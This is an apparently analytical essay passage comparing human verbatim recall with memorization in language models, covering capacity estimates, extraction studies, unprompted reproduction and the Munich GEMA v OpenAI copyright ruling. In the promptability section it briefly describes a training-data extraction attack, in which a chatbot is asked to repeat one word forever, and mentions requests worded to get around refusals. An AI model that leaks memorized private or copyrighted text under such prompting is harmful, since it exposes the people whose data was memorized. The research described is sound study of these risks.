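For someone who wants to quote a text, a gap is a safer mistake than a plausible wrong line, because the gap is visible and the wrong line looks correct. A song's copyright owner, by contrast, has less to object to when a model recalls the lyrics badly, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, invented lyrics don't infringe anyone's copyright.

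### Whether exact words prove a stored copy

A child who recites a rhyme perfectly may not have stored it whole. In the 1970s, Rubin described recall of familiar passages roughly as a chain of stored pieces. Twenty years later, he was arguing that people can rely on a text's form for much of their recall.

Rubin, Ciobanu and Langston (1997), in *Children's memory for counting-out rhymes*, studied rhymes such as "Eenie, meenie, miney, mo", which children use to choose who gets an unpleasant role in a game. The wording has to stay fixed because a changed word could change who is chosen. Many of the children are too young to read the rhyme, yet it has barely changed in a century. Every sound in its first line belongs to some pattern. "Meenie", "miney" and "mo" alliterate, "eenie" is contained in "meenie", and "mo" rhymes with "toe" and "go", so almost any change would break a pattern. The unstressed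 "the" in the second line has no such ties, and children sometimes change it to "his" or "its". When people in the 1940s began to replace a racial slur in the rhyme, children tried many two-syllable words and settled on "tiger", which alliterates with "toe".

To check that this was not limited to English, the researchers asked 159 children in and around Bucharest for the rhymes they used. The children gave 284 performances of 26 different rhymes, none of them borrowed from English. About 79% of the words repeated, rhymed or alliterated with another word, compared with 84% in English. The most common rhyme came up 63 times. Forty-nine children gave it in identical words, and another twelve, all girls, shared a different last line. The interviewer had used the first line as an example, which may have helped. Rubin and colleagues concluded that a strong enough form can produce verbatim recall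 without rote learning.

That conclusion goes a little too far. All 26 rhymes have much the same form, so a child can't work out from the form which one to say. The child must have remembered something about the particular rhyme, perhaps its subject and its opening words. The form reduces how much a child needs to remember.

The form can even supply words that a person never heard. In *Oral Traditions as Collective Memories*, Rubin (2009) describes a second group of 27 students who learned the railway ballad with 24 words replaced to break the sound patterns. For example, "mighty rough road" became "mighty tough road" and "saying Steve" became "telling Steve". These students recalled only 24% of the replacements, while the other group recalled 51% of the original words. Nobody remembered "telling Steve", but two students wrote "saying Steve", and another restored "rough". Three restorations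 are few, but anyone comparing those answers with the original would have taken the restored words as evidence that the students had heard it.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found something similar on a much larger scale. They trained a model, gave it the first 25 tokens of every document in its training data, and collected the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly, about 150,000 for a model with 1.6 billion weights. They then deleted these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

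Near-copies explain most of the result, because the deletion had removed only exact matches. The researchers searched the original training data for near-copies of a few of these passages, chosen at random, and found some every time. When they instead removed any text that matched a passage for even five tokens in a row, the share fell to about 1%, and the remaining passages were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case where a model had composed an ordinary sentence of prose and happened to match the original.

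In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a model of similar size and about six times as much training text. Their model completed 74.4% of the passages without having seen any of them verbatim. The difference between 40% and 74.4% may come from the data or the passages, so it doesn't show that the effect is growing.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can reconstruct an exact text from damaged versions of it. They took a post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, published after the models were trained, and made up to 2,000 versions of it, each with about half the tokens replaced at random. After further training on these versions alone, even a model with half a billion weights reproduced the original word for word. No version was a true copy of the post, but together they contained all of it.

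These experiments show that a long exact completion doesn't prove that one particular document was in the training data, though people often infer this. They do less to weaken the complaint against models, because such a completion usually does show that the data contained the text in some form. A songwriter will hardly care whether the model learned the lyric from the official sheet or from fifty fans' mistyped versions.

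Code needs a different check, because so much of it is routine that two programmers may write the same thing independently. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 32B, one saved before a final stage of training and one after it. Both versions were given the openings of 5,000 Python functions from that stage's data. The later version produced near-exact copies of 1.6% of the functions, but the earlier version, which had not yet trained on that data, already produced 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were ones that the later version could reproduce and the earlier one could not. The figures don't subtract exactly because the two versions succeeded on slightly different functions. The earlier version may have seen similar code before, so its 1.2% may reflect memory as well as good guessing. Even so,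 reporting only the 1.6% would overstate what the final stage added by about three times.

Meeus and colleagues also looked for functions that the model had remembered in different words. They ran the generated code and the original on the same inputs and compared the results. Depending on the programming language, the later version of the model reproduced the behavior of between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions while sharing little of their text, where the earlier version could not. One training function contained fixed values for particular cities, and the later version wrote differently structured code that gave the same results on 80% of the inputs. This is memory for gist, which may matter more than the wording to a company whose trading method is in the code. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may only mean that the later version was better at programming. But a test of exact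 wording alone would miss most of these cases.

### When exactness counts against a model

In many cases, people recall an impression of a text while language models reproduce a copy. This difference makes exact recall a fault only if recall ought to be inexact, which is false of anything a person wants to quote.

The Gettysburg Address has about 270 words. A chatbot that recalled each word with 98% accuracy, which is about how well JB recites when he has rehearsed, would get five or six wrong. Nobody would prefer it to a chatbot that got them all right. An error that makes a person's recitation seem more human can make copied code useless. Meeus and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the functions that closely matched an original in wording did not behave like it when run.

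Exact recall is no more a fault in a lyric still in copyright than in a text the model is free to recite. If a developer reduced a model's accuracy on copyrighted lyrics to JB's level, a fan would still get the song with a handful of wrong words and would have little more reason to buy it than before. To protect the songwriter, the accuracy would have to fall until only the subject of the song was left. The objection is therefore to the model giving out the lyric at all, which is a question of harm and permission.

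Two complaints about fidelity are still valid. The first is the case of the private phone number, where the user wanted something new and the model gave exact memorized text instead. The second is that a model's recall is often not exact enough for how people use it. Someone who asks for the words of a song wants a quotation, so an answer that mixes real lines with invented ones doesn't meet the request.

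## Scale: how much is kept, from how little exposure, and how far it is repeated

If a chatbot got every lyric right, someone who objects to its invented lyrics would be satisfied, but someone who objects to the scale of its recall would be more worried. "Scale" can mean that a model holds too much text, picks it up too easily, or recites it to too many people. These objections lead to different conclusions about training, and a critic can be right about one and wrong about the others.

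### How much a person and a model can hold

Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 how much people remember by treating memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and then took sensitive tests, often multiple choice, minutes to days later. To allow for guessing, he often used the scores of people who had never seen or heard the material. He converted the adjusted results into bits (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely) and divided by the time spent studying.

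People remembered close to two bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes, though Merkle thinks the figure is probably right only to within a factor of ten. Estimates based on the brain's hardware are far higher. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) cites an upper bound of 10¹³ bits, based on the number of synapses in the cortex. Merkle objects to counting synapses because a synapse may exist without contributing to memory.

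Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of models by filling them up. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a list of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored something about those particular sequences:

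bits stored = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions

As the researchers added sequences, this total rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences. Across the models they tested, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, the size of Llama 3.1 70B, that would give

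70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits, or about 31.5 gigabytes

which is some 250 times Landauer's figure for a person.

Other experiments have found lower capacities. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured 2 bits per weight in models that were shown each made-up fact a thousand times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different family of small models, and measured 0.78.

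| | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Person, Landauer | about 1 billion | Memory tests, extended over a lifetime |
| Person, synapse count | up to 10,000 billion | Anatomy |
| 70-billion-weight model, at 0.78 bits per weight | 55 billion | Random labels |
| The same model, at 2 bits per weight | 140 billion | Made-up facts |
| The same model, at 3.6 bits per weight | 252 billion | Random sequences |

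Landauer and Morris measured different things, so the table does not show that a model remembers more than a person. Landauer estimated how much people retain of what they see and hear, and he titled his 1988 reply to a critic *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Morris and colleagues measured the most that a model can hold when it has nothing else to learn. The nearest human equivalent is the synapse count, and by that measure a brain could hold about forty times as much as the model.

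The closest equivalent of Landauer's figure for a model would be the amount it retains about particular texts after ordinary training. Morris and colleagues studied this too, in much smaller models. Once the training text exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and began to learn patterns that many passages share. A 70-billion-weight model trained on the web should therefore hold far less wording than its ceiling. The ceiling is also an extrapolation, since the largest model in the random-sequence tests had about 20 million weights.

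Even at full capacity, such a model could store only a small fraction of its training text. Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so 252 billion bits would allow one bit for every 60 tokens. If each token of a novel took as many bits to store as a random one, the model would have room for some 170,000 novels of 100,000 words. That is a little less than the whole of Books3 and about 0.15% of the training text. English is much easier to predict than random tokens, so the true limit would be several times higher, but a model that reached it would have no capacity left for anything else.

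That shows a model doesn't keep a copy of everything it reads. It could still keep every famous book and song, though, and a songwriter whose lyric it keeps isn't helped by the fact that it doesn't keep the other 99% of what it reads.

### How little exposure it takes

JB learned the 60,000 words of *Paradise Lost* in 3,000 to 4,000 hours, or 15 to 20 words an hour. The hours are his own estimate, and Seamon and colleagues warn that people can overstate how long they practised in the past. Even if he took half as long, he learned only 30 to 40 words an hour.

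People take in information slowly when they memorize exact words. If each word of *Paradise Lost* counts for ten bits, the poem comes to 600,000 bits, about a twentieth of the 12.5 million that Mollica and Piantadosi think an average adult has learned about English. JB would have learned it at roughly 0.05 bits a second, a fortieth of Landauer's rate. Landauer's subjects did better because they could pass most of their tests with a vague memory, while JB had to produce every word in order.

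A language model can learn to finish a sentence after seeing it three times. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) showed this with 19 models, the largest of which had 13 billion weights, using 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in any model's training data. A model passed the recognition test if it assigned a higher probability to a sentence it had studied than to one it had not. After one exposure, almost all the models were nearly always right, even when the two sentences differed by one synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". In the recall test, the model got the first half of a sentence and had to produce the second. One exposure was not enough, but after two, the best models did very well on ordinary sentences, and after three, most were nearly perfect.

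Kuhbandner's readers took a very similar synonym test after reading a book chapter once, and remembered 20.9% of the tested words. Orhan's own comparison is with people who took a sentence-recognition test in the 1960s, and they also did worse than the models. These comparisons somewhat favor the models, because Orhan tried many training settings over about 20,000 runs to find those that gave the best memory, and nobody does that for human readers.

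The models also forgot quickly. When Orhan kept training one of them on sentences from news articles, its recall of the blog sentences collapsed within about ten updates to its weights. Recall then declined gradually, and a few of the blog sentences were still almost intact after 100,000 updates. Psychologists have found that people who learned Spanish at school follow a similar curve, losing much of it soon afterwards but keeping some for decades.

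In ordinary training, the copies of a passage are scattered among billions of other tokens, so a model has a lot of time to forget one copy before it sees the next. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 83 billion tokens that included extracts from old books, each repeated between 1 and 128 times. They prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of an extract. No model reproduced even the next 50 tokens exactly if the extract had appeared fewer than eight times. Their largest model, with 8 billion weights, reproduced 8,000 tokens without an error for 46 of the 500 extracts that had appeared 32 times, and for 248 of the 500 that had appeared 128 times. JB would need 300 to 400 hours to learn a passage of that length, about 6,000 words.

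Eight exposures is not a fixed threshold. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that a model memorizes a text less well when the same number of copies sits in a larger body of training data. Still, the gap between models and people is wide. Students who heard a ballad ten times in a row recalled only about half of the words Rubin tested.

Learning easily is not a fault, but it matters here because copyright law, on Robert Brauneis's argument, takes for granted human limits such as slow learning. At JB's pace, a 100,000-word novel would take at least 5,000 hours to learn, and there are quicker ways to give a novel away. Because memorizing a long text was so hard, a person who could recite one had nearly always decided to learn it, whereas nobody decides which novels a model learns and which it forgets.

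### Which texts stay

Language models do not retain the wording of most of their training text. Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text and found that, when the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages that were not in it. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, reviews the wider research and concludes that most sequences in a large training set leave no detectable trace.

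Models reproduce only a minority of texts, and the literature they reproduce is largely what schools teach. D'Souza and Mimno (2023), in *The Chatbot and the Canon*, asked four models for 240 poems by 60 poets published in the United States, from the eighteenth century to the present. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, produced 71 when given the title and poet. Google's PaLM produced 9, and two smaller models, Pythia 12B and GPT-2, produced none. A poem counted as reproduced if the errors came to no more than 30% of its length, which allows for variant editions but also for many wrong words.

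The best predictor of ChatGPT's success was whether the poet appeared in the 1983 edition of *The Norton Anthology of Poetry*, which schools commonly use. The poet's century and the length of the poet's Wikipedia page were weaker predictors. The specific edition probably matters little, because the editions overlap so much. The poet's race and gender made no significant difference, but this is limited evidence of fairness because the analysis already took the anthology into account. If the anthology's editors had favoured white men, the analysis would hide most of the effect. In D'Souza and Mimno's tests, ChatGPT consistently failed to recognize James Madison Bell, a prominent Black poet of the nineteenth century.

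Law professor Matthew Sag uses this unevenness to argue against critics who, as they often do, call a model a compressed copy of its training data, like an MP3 of a song. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, he argues that an MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of sound from every recording, according to rules that engineers chose in advance, whereas memorization in models is "uneven, incidental, and difficult to anticipate". Extra copies of a work make memorization more likely and their timing matters, but beyond that, Sag says, nobody can predict which works a model will retain or how much of them.

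The tests on whole books support Sag. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far more of *The Alchemist* than two models of similar size, so no one could have predicted from the book's popularity which models could recite it.

But developers can see somewhat more than Sag suggests. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) studied fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of texts. It compared sequences that a model went on to memorize with similar ones that it didn't, matched so that the model had found them about equally hard at the start. The two groups differed in how much of their wording recurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. The text's structure may matter too. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that large enough models are less likely to memorize structurally complex sequences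 when the number of copies is moderate, though small models show the reverse. A developer who can search the training data could therefore draw up a rough list of texts at risk, while an outsider without that access has to test the model one book at a time.

People also tend to memorize what they have heard most often, such as the 23rd Psalm, a national anthem or the chorus of a Beatles song, and schools, churches and radio stations choose much of it for them. But people memorize other texts by choice. JB picked *Paradise Lost* because it was "difficult and long", and Seamon and colleagues mention a nineteenth-century report of someone who could recite Gibbon's *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*. Because these choices differ, a thousand people together know many more poems than any one of them does. Conversations with the same chatbot all draw on the same memorized texts, although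 D'Souza and Mimno found that ChatGPT might produce a poem one minute and claim not to know it the next.

### One reciter and a billion listeners

Suppose a singer knows one song and performs it to a billion listeners without a licence. Her memory is ordinary, but the songwriter has a serious complaint. The remedy, as with the perfect reciter's telephone service, is to stop the performances or make her pay for them, and neither requires changing her memory.

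If a million people each learned a different book and recited it only to their friends, together they would hold about 100 billion words, far more than anyone has extracted from a model. At JB's pace, they would have spent at least five billion hours learning them. The authors would lose almost nothing. Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451* ends with a small band of such people, who have memorized books that the state burns, and readers see them as heroes.

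If a company then connects the million reciters to a switchboard so that anyone can call and hear any book for free, the publishers will sue. The reciters remember the same words as they did the day before, but their recitations can now reach anyone who calls. Because the objection came with this change, it suggests that most of the argument people make about memory is about reach.

Reaching many listeners does no harm if the reciters know only nursery rhymes. The damage depends roughly on how many protected works the reciters know and how many listeners would otherwise have paid. The singer has a tiny repertoire and a vast audience, and the million readers have the opposite. A popular chatbot can have a large repertoire and a large audience at once, which no human reciter has ever had. The damage in practice is uncertain because the size of the audience is the number of people who could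 ask for a text, and researchers have rarely studied how many do.

A large audience multiplies benefits too. A chatbot that gives the Gettysburg Address correctly to millions of students is more useful than a teacher who gives it to thirty. But gaps in a chatbot's knowledge also affect more people. Students whose teacher has never heard of James Madison Bell can learn about him from another teacher, but if a chatbot that millions of students consult lacks information about him, many of them may never come across his work. D'Souza and Mimno fear that models will pass on the existing canon in this way. Their concern is also about scale, but the remedy would be for models to memorize more poems.

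### Whether reach can make training faulty

A developer can accept all this and reply that a model's reach depends on how it is deployed. The same weights could sit on a researcher's disk with no audience or run a chatbot with millions of users. Training ends before anyone makes that choice, so the choice can't determine whether the training was faulty. Sag similarly argues that the memorization that matters for fair use is the kind "that finds its way into production", and Judge Alsup relied on filters that kept infringing text from Claude's users.

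Xu and colleagues repeated book extracts up to 128 times so that their models would memorize some of them, and they did. The models would be a poor choice for a public chatbot if the extracts were still in copyright, but nothing in their weights has malfunctioned.

The size of a model's audience still matters to how its developer ought to train it. An engineer chooses a car's brakes for the speeds it will reach on the road, and weak brakes are a design fault even while the car is parked. A company that trains a model for the public knows beforehand that it hopes for a very large audience and that often-repeated works are likely to stay in the weights. It also has some ability to prevent this. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models trained to resist memorization, whose recall of book passages stayed at the level for unseen text even when the passages had appeared 128 times. If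 a company knew the risk and could reasonably have reduced it, the size of the audience is a good reason to call its training careless, though not a reason to say that the model learned badly.

How much training is to blame for regurgitation depends on what the developer can do afterwards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still filter its answers. A company that publishes the weights has its last chance during training to decide what every copy can recite, so it has to plan then for users it can foresee but not supervise.

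A developer can test a finished model on the most widely copied books before release, much as outside researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B afterwards. Not being able to predict which books a model will keep is therefore a fair excuse for being surprised by the result, but a weak one for releasing the model.

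## Promptability: what it takes to bring the text out, and who controls it

A developer who tests a model on famous books before release has to decide how hard to try to extract the text. Two models might have memorized a novel equally well, yet one prints it for anybody who types the title, while the other prints it only after a researcher has worked on it for a week. Critics who call a model's recall too promptable worry about how little effort this can take. They say that a stranger can make a model recite, whereas a person decides when to recite and to whom.

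### Five requests, from weakest to strongest

| Request | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated task | Sometimes repeats another person's idea as new | Often includes short runs of existing text, and now and then a long one |
| The title | Sings a chorus, or draws a blank | Prints a famous lyric or poem, refuses, or invents one |
| The first line | Carries on until a link fails | In rare cases carries on for a whole novel |
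| A long exact passage | Can often resume a well-learned text from the middle | Completes text that shorter prompts don't bring out |
| An effort to defeat refusals | May give in to money or flattery | May print text that it declined to print when asked plainly |

Most of this order follows from how much of the text the asker has to supply. Lemley and Cooper use the same idea to explain what it means for a machine to contain a text. A person can retrieve a document stored on a computer by giving only its name. Microsoft Word can also display *Hamlet*, but only if someone types the play into it, so nobody thinks Word contains the play. The less of a text the asker supplies, the stronger the evidence that the rest came from the person or machine they asked.

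By that measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized a few books very strongly. It produced a near-exact copy of the first Harry Potter novel from a short snippet of the opening, and Lemley and Cooper also got hundreds of pages of *1984* from it, nearly word for word, by typing in the first sentence. Most of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, however, came out only after prefixes of 800 tokens. Someone who pastes in 800 tokens to get the next 50 supplies sixteen times as much text as they receive, and must already have the book. Researchers can learn a lot from such a test about what the weights hold, much as a good cue shows that a person hasn't really forgotten a line, but they learn very little about what a reader without the book could get.

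Deliberate attacks don't fit the order as neatly, because an attacker may supply none of the text. When researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to repeat a single word such as "poem" forever, some of its output was verbatim training text. Nothing like this works on people. The attacker can't choose what comes out, so the attack is a poor way to get a particular novel. But it does endanger private information, because the attacker doesn't need to know whose information the model holds.

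Responsibility also depends on the request. If a user asks for a travel article and gets somebody else's paragraph, the user did nothing to cause it. If a user asks for a lyric by title, the system has done what the user wanted, and any wrong lies in the lack of permission. A user who pastes in half a chapter, or words a request to get around a refusal, bears much of the responsibility for the output. The less the user does to elicit the text, the more reason there is to blame the model or its developer.

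### Text that nobody asked for

Most extraction research concerns deliberate attempts to get training text out of a model. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, instead gave 3,696 ordinary requests to 2024 versions of eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The requests covered fifteen tasks, including short stories, film reviews, recommendation letters, news articles and a tutorial on setting up a web server.

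The developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers used ten terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022 as a stand-in. They looked for runs of at least 50 characters (about nine words) in the models' answers that also appeared in the stand-in, ignoring text from the request. The overlap rate is the share of an answer made up of these matching runs. The stand-in lacked newer web pages and private sources, so the true rates could be higher.

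On average, between about 7% (Gemini 1.5) and just over 15% (Claude 3 Opus) of a model's text overlapped with the web. Encyclopedia articles had the highest rate, at over 27%, and factual writing had at least three times the rate of creative writing. Rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations between users and older chatbots.

Some of the matches were distinctive, but others were phrases anyone might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", so the 7% to 15% is not a rate of plagiarism. Longer runs are better evidence of memorization, and they were much rarer. About 2.5% of the answers contained a matching run of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The second figure can reflect only a handful of answers. In one, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and in another, Claude 3 Haiku reproduced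 1,024 characters of code in the web-server tutorial.

Memorization also explains part of the shorter overlap. When the researchers asked for news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the model's training ended as for events after it. If the matches had come only from stock journalistic phrases, the two rates should have been about the same.

The researchers then ran the same test on people's writing, using short stories, answers to questions and 4,388 film reviews posted online after the models' training ended. The median overlap was zero for all three kinds of writing, so at least half of the texts of each kind contained no matching run of 50 characters. But the average for film reviews was above 7%, as high as for some of the models. Of the 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text, 101 were copies of older reviews on the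 same site and 21 were copies from other sites.

Those reviewers were almost certainly copying text in front of them, so their average isn't evidence about human memory. Without them, people and models clearly differ. A few people copied nearly everything and most copied nothing, whereas the typical answer from most of the models contained a little copied text. The people could also look things up while they wrote, so Aerni and colleagues expect the gap would be wider if people wrote from memory.

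Nobody seems to know whether the chatbots of late 2026 do better. Aerni and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1-preview models, but those date from 2024 too. In July 2026, Lemley and Cooper could name only two studies that came close to measuring how often models reproduce training text unprompted, Aerni and colleagues' and one other, and called both very limited.

### When people do it

The human counterpart is cryptomnesia. Brown and Murphy, who ran the first experiments on it in 1989, had people in groups of four take turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Each person then tried to recall the items they had named, and after that to come up with new ones nobody had mentioned. Brown and Murphy told them not to repeat other people's items, but about 3% to 9% of the answers did, depending on the task.

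Those percentages count something different from the models' 7% to 15%. A person who says "trombone" after someone else has said it repeats one word, which they might have thought of independently, while the models' matches ran to nine words or more. The experiment is more useful as evidence that people can reproduce something they heard a few minutes earlier and believe it is their own, even when they are trying not to repeat it.

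The best-known legal case involves George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord", released in 1970, which has much the same tune as "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons in 1963. The owner of the older song sued, and in 1976 a federal judge in New York, Richard Owen, ruled against Harrison. Owen did not think Harrison had copied on purpose. But Harrison had known the earlier song, and Owen concluded that it had come back to him without his recognizing it. This was still infringement, he wrote, and "no less so even though subconsciously accomplished".

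People can occasionally reproduce a long text without remembering that they have encountered it. In 1891, when she was eleven, Helen Keller wrote a story called "The Frost King" that closely followed a published story by Margaret Canby, often in the same words. Someone had apparently spelled the story into her hand a few years earlier, and she did not remember it. Her case is famous partly because it is unusual.

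Harrison and Keller, like the perfect reciter, mistook a memory for an invention. Under the *Harrison* ruling, good faith doesn't remove the injury to the person whose work it was. Good faith is harder to define for a chatbot, so the sensible comparison is with the user. Someone who publishes a chatbot's travel article under their own name may infringe as innocently as Harrison did, with less chance of noticing, because they may never have read the original.

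### Whether a model can tell that it is reciting

Harrison's mistake was an exception. People usually know when they are quoting, so they can name the source, stop, or refuse to start. The evidence on whether models can do the same is mixed.

Models are unreliable at naming sources. Aerni and colleagues found many genuine quotations in models' answers, including lines from interviews and films. The models attributed some to the right speaker and others to the wrong one or to no one. People misattribute quotations too, but they seldom forget that a famous film line is a quotation. Earlier tests on poems found that ChatGPT could produce a poem and on another occasion claim not to know it.

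Models can reduce their copying to some extent when told to. Aerni and colleagues repeated part of their study with an instruction that discouraged copying from the internet. Average overlap fell from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama 3.1 models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models, but some answers still contained matching runs of 600 or 700 characters. Brown and Murphy's volunteers also failed to follow a similar instruction fully, but they repeated single items rather than whole paragraphs.

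Several chatbots are good at refusing requests that name a song. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused every request for English lyrics in the tests described earlier. To refuse, a system has to recognize what the user wants, which it can do before producing any of the words and without recognizing the lyric itself. It could therefore refuse a song by title every time and still include two lines of it in a birthday speech without marking them as a quotation.

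A model would need some internal trace of recitation to recognize the words, and its near-certainty about memorized tokens provides one. According to the published facts in *GEMA v OpenAI*, researchers can use token probabilities to detect memorized output even without the training data. But the trace is weak for short passages. Aerni and colleagues measured how surprising each 50-character run was, and found a median perplexity of about 282 for copied runs and 370 for the others. This suggests that a lot of ordinary prose must be as predictable as a lot of copied prose.

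The trace also has no effect unless something acts on it. The decoding procedure doesn't compare the growing answer with any source, but some companies add a separate program that does. For example, Google's Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned an error marked "recitation" instead of an answer, and OpenAI's models sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. In such cases the company's software, not the model, is in control.

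When people recite a text, the same person can recognize it as a quotation and choose to withhold it. A chatbot's output depends on the user, who chooses the request, the weights, which determine which words are likely, and the company, which decides what to train on and what to let through. This raises the question of which of them is responsible when a chatbot reproduces a lyric, which a court in Munich has had to answer.

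### Plain requests in Munich

GEMA's claim concerned nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". LG München I's published decision, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes how GEMA's lawyers tested the songs. They asked for the lyrics by title, or asked for the chorus and then the first and second verses. They used GPT-4 and custom assistants built on GPT-4o with web search switched off. Their instructions described the assistant as an expert who knew all lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely.

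Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. OpenAI argued that its models held only relationships between tokens, that the user's request determined the answer, and that GEMA had provoked the answers by trying its prompts repeatedly. It also pointed out that the answers varied, which GEMA blamed on the randomness OpenAI had built into decoding.

The court's reasoning went roughly like this:

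1. The lyrics were in the training data, and recognizable parts of them came back in answer to simple requests. The songs are too long and complex for this to be a coincidence.
2. The lyrics are therefore reproducibly contained in the model. It makes no difference how the weights encode them, or whether anybody can find the place.
3. Under German law, a copy exists if a work is physically fixed and people can perceive it, even indirectly with the help of a machine. The chatbot provides that help.
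4. The legal exception for text and data mining covers the copying needed to prepare training data, but it does not cover lyrics that stay in the model.
5. OpenAI is responsible for the answers, because it chose the data and built and ran the models. A user who provokes an answer might take over that responsibility, but someone who makes a simple request does not.

The last step divides requests in much the same way as the order above. When the user gives only a title, the company controls the output, and at some point further up that order the user takes control. The court didn't need to say where, because GEMA had supplied no lyrics. The assistant's instructions are the weakest part of GEMA's evidence, since few fans would write them. But an instruction to be accurate doesn't contain the lyrics, so they must still have come from the weights.

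Andrés Guadamuz, a scholar of intellectual property law, objected on his blog, TechnoLlama, that very little text came out. The longest unbroken run from "36 Grad" was 25 words, the best result for "Über den Wolken" was just over 70, and some songs yielded as few as 15 words, mixed with invented lines. Guadamuz accepts that the models reproduced some of the lyrics but disagrees with the court about who is liable for the output.

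A 15-word match seems thin evidence that a model contains a song, and it would fail the standard extraction test, which requires about 38 words in English. But that test prompts the model with the preceding 50 tokens of the text, while GEMA supplied only a title, so a shorter match counts for more. Seventy words of a verse produced from a title alone are better evidence of memorization than 38 words produced after a long quotation. For the songs with the shortest matches, the court's finding is better supported if it means that the model contains some lines rather than the whole lyric.

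The decision also seems to conflict less with the English ruling on Stable Diffusion than headlines suggested. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) compared the two rulings and concluded that they differ mainly on the evidence. The English judge accepted that image models can memorize, but Getty Images had not shown that any of its own pictures were in the weights. GEMA's evidence included a side-by-side comparison of the lyrics and the answers.

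OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI*) and was still undecided when Lemley and Cooper published their article in July 2026. The regional court saw no need to ask the European Court of Justice for guidance, but a Hungarian case already pending there, C-250/25, may settle some of the same points (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

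Meanwhile the regional court reached a similar result about music at the end of July 2026, when it ruled against Suno, a company whose software generates songs, in a case about six compositions. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reported the ruling as another win for GEMA. The court again reasoned that a model copies a song if the song can be retrieved from it. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model's weights to an MP3 file.

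### How easy is easy enough

Lemley and Cooper think that American courts will probably settle on a stricter version of the same idea. In their view, a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to get the work out. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the copyright cases, including the ones against Meta and Anthropic, and says that he had no clients as of July 2026.)

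Two of their cases are easy to decide. Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *1984*, because anyone with the first sentence can get the model to produce the book. It does not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, because thousands of attempts produced nothing substantial. They find it difficult to decide about the works in between, where a passage appears perhaps once in a thousand tries.

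They argue that a passage the model produces once in 1,000 tries probably isn't a stored copy. On the other 999 tries, the model produces some other text, and nobody thinks all of those texts were stored in the weights beforehand. If every possible output counted as stored, one model would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It seems inconsistent to treat the one infringing output differently. They compare the weights to ingredients and write that "a collection of ingredients is not an end product."

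They also give the best objection to this argument. The memorized passage may have a probability of one in a thousand, while each of the other outputs has a probability of one in a hundred million. Then the model is 100,000 times as likely to produce the passage as any particular alternative, which would be surprising if its weights held only loose ingredients. A program that searches for the likeliest continuation, instead of sampling, might even find the passage on every run. Whether the weights contain a copy would then depend on which program the user runs.

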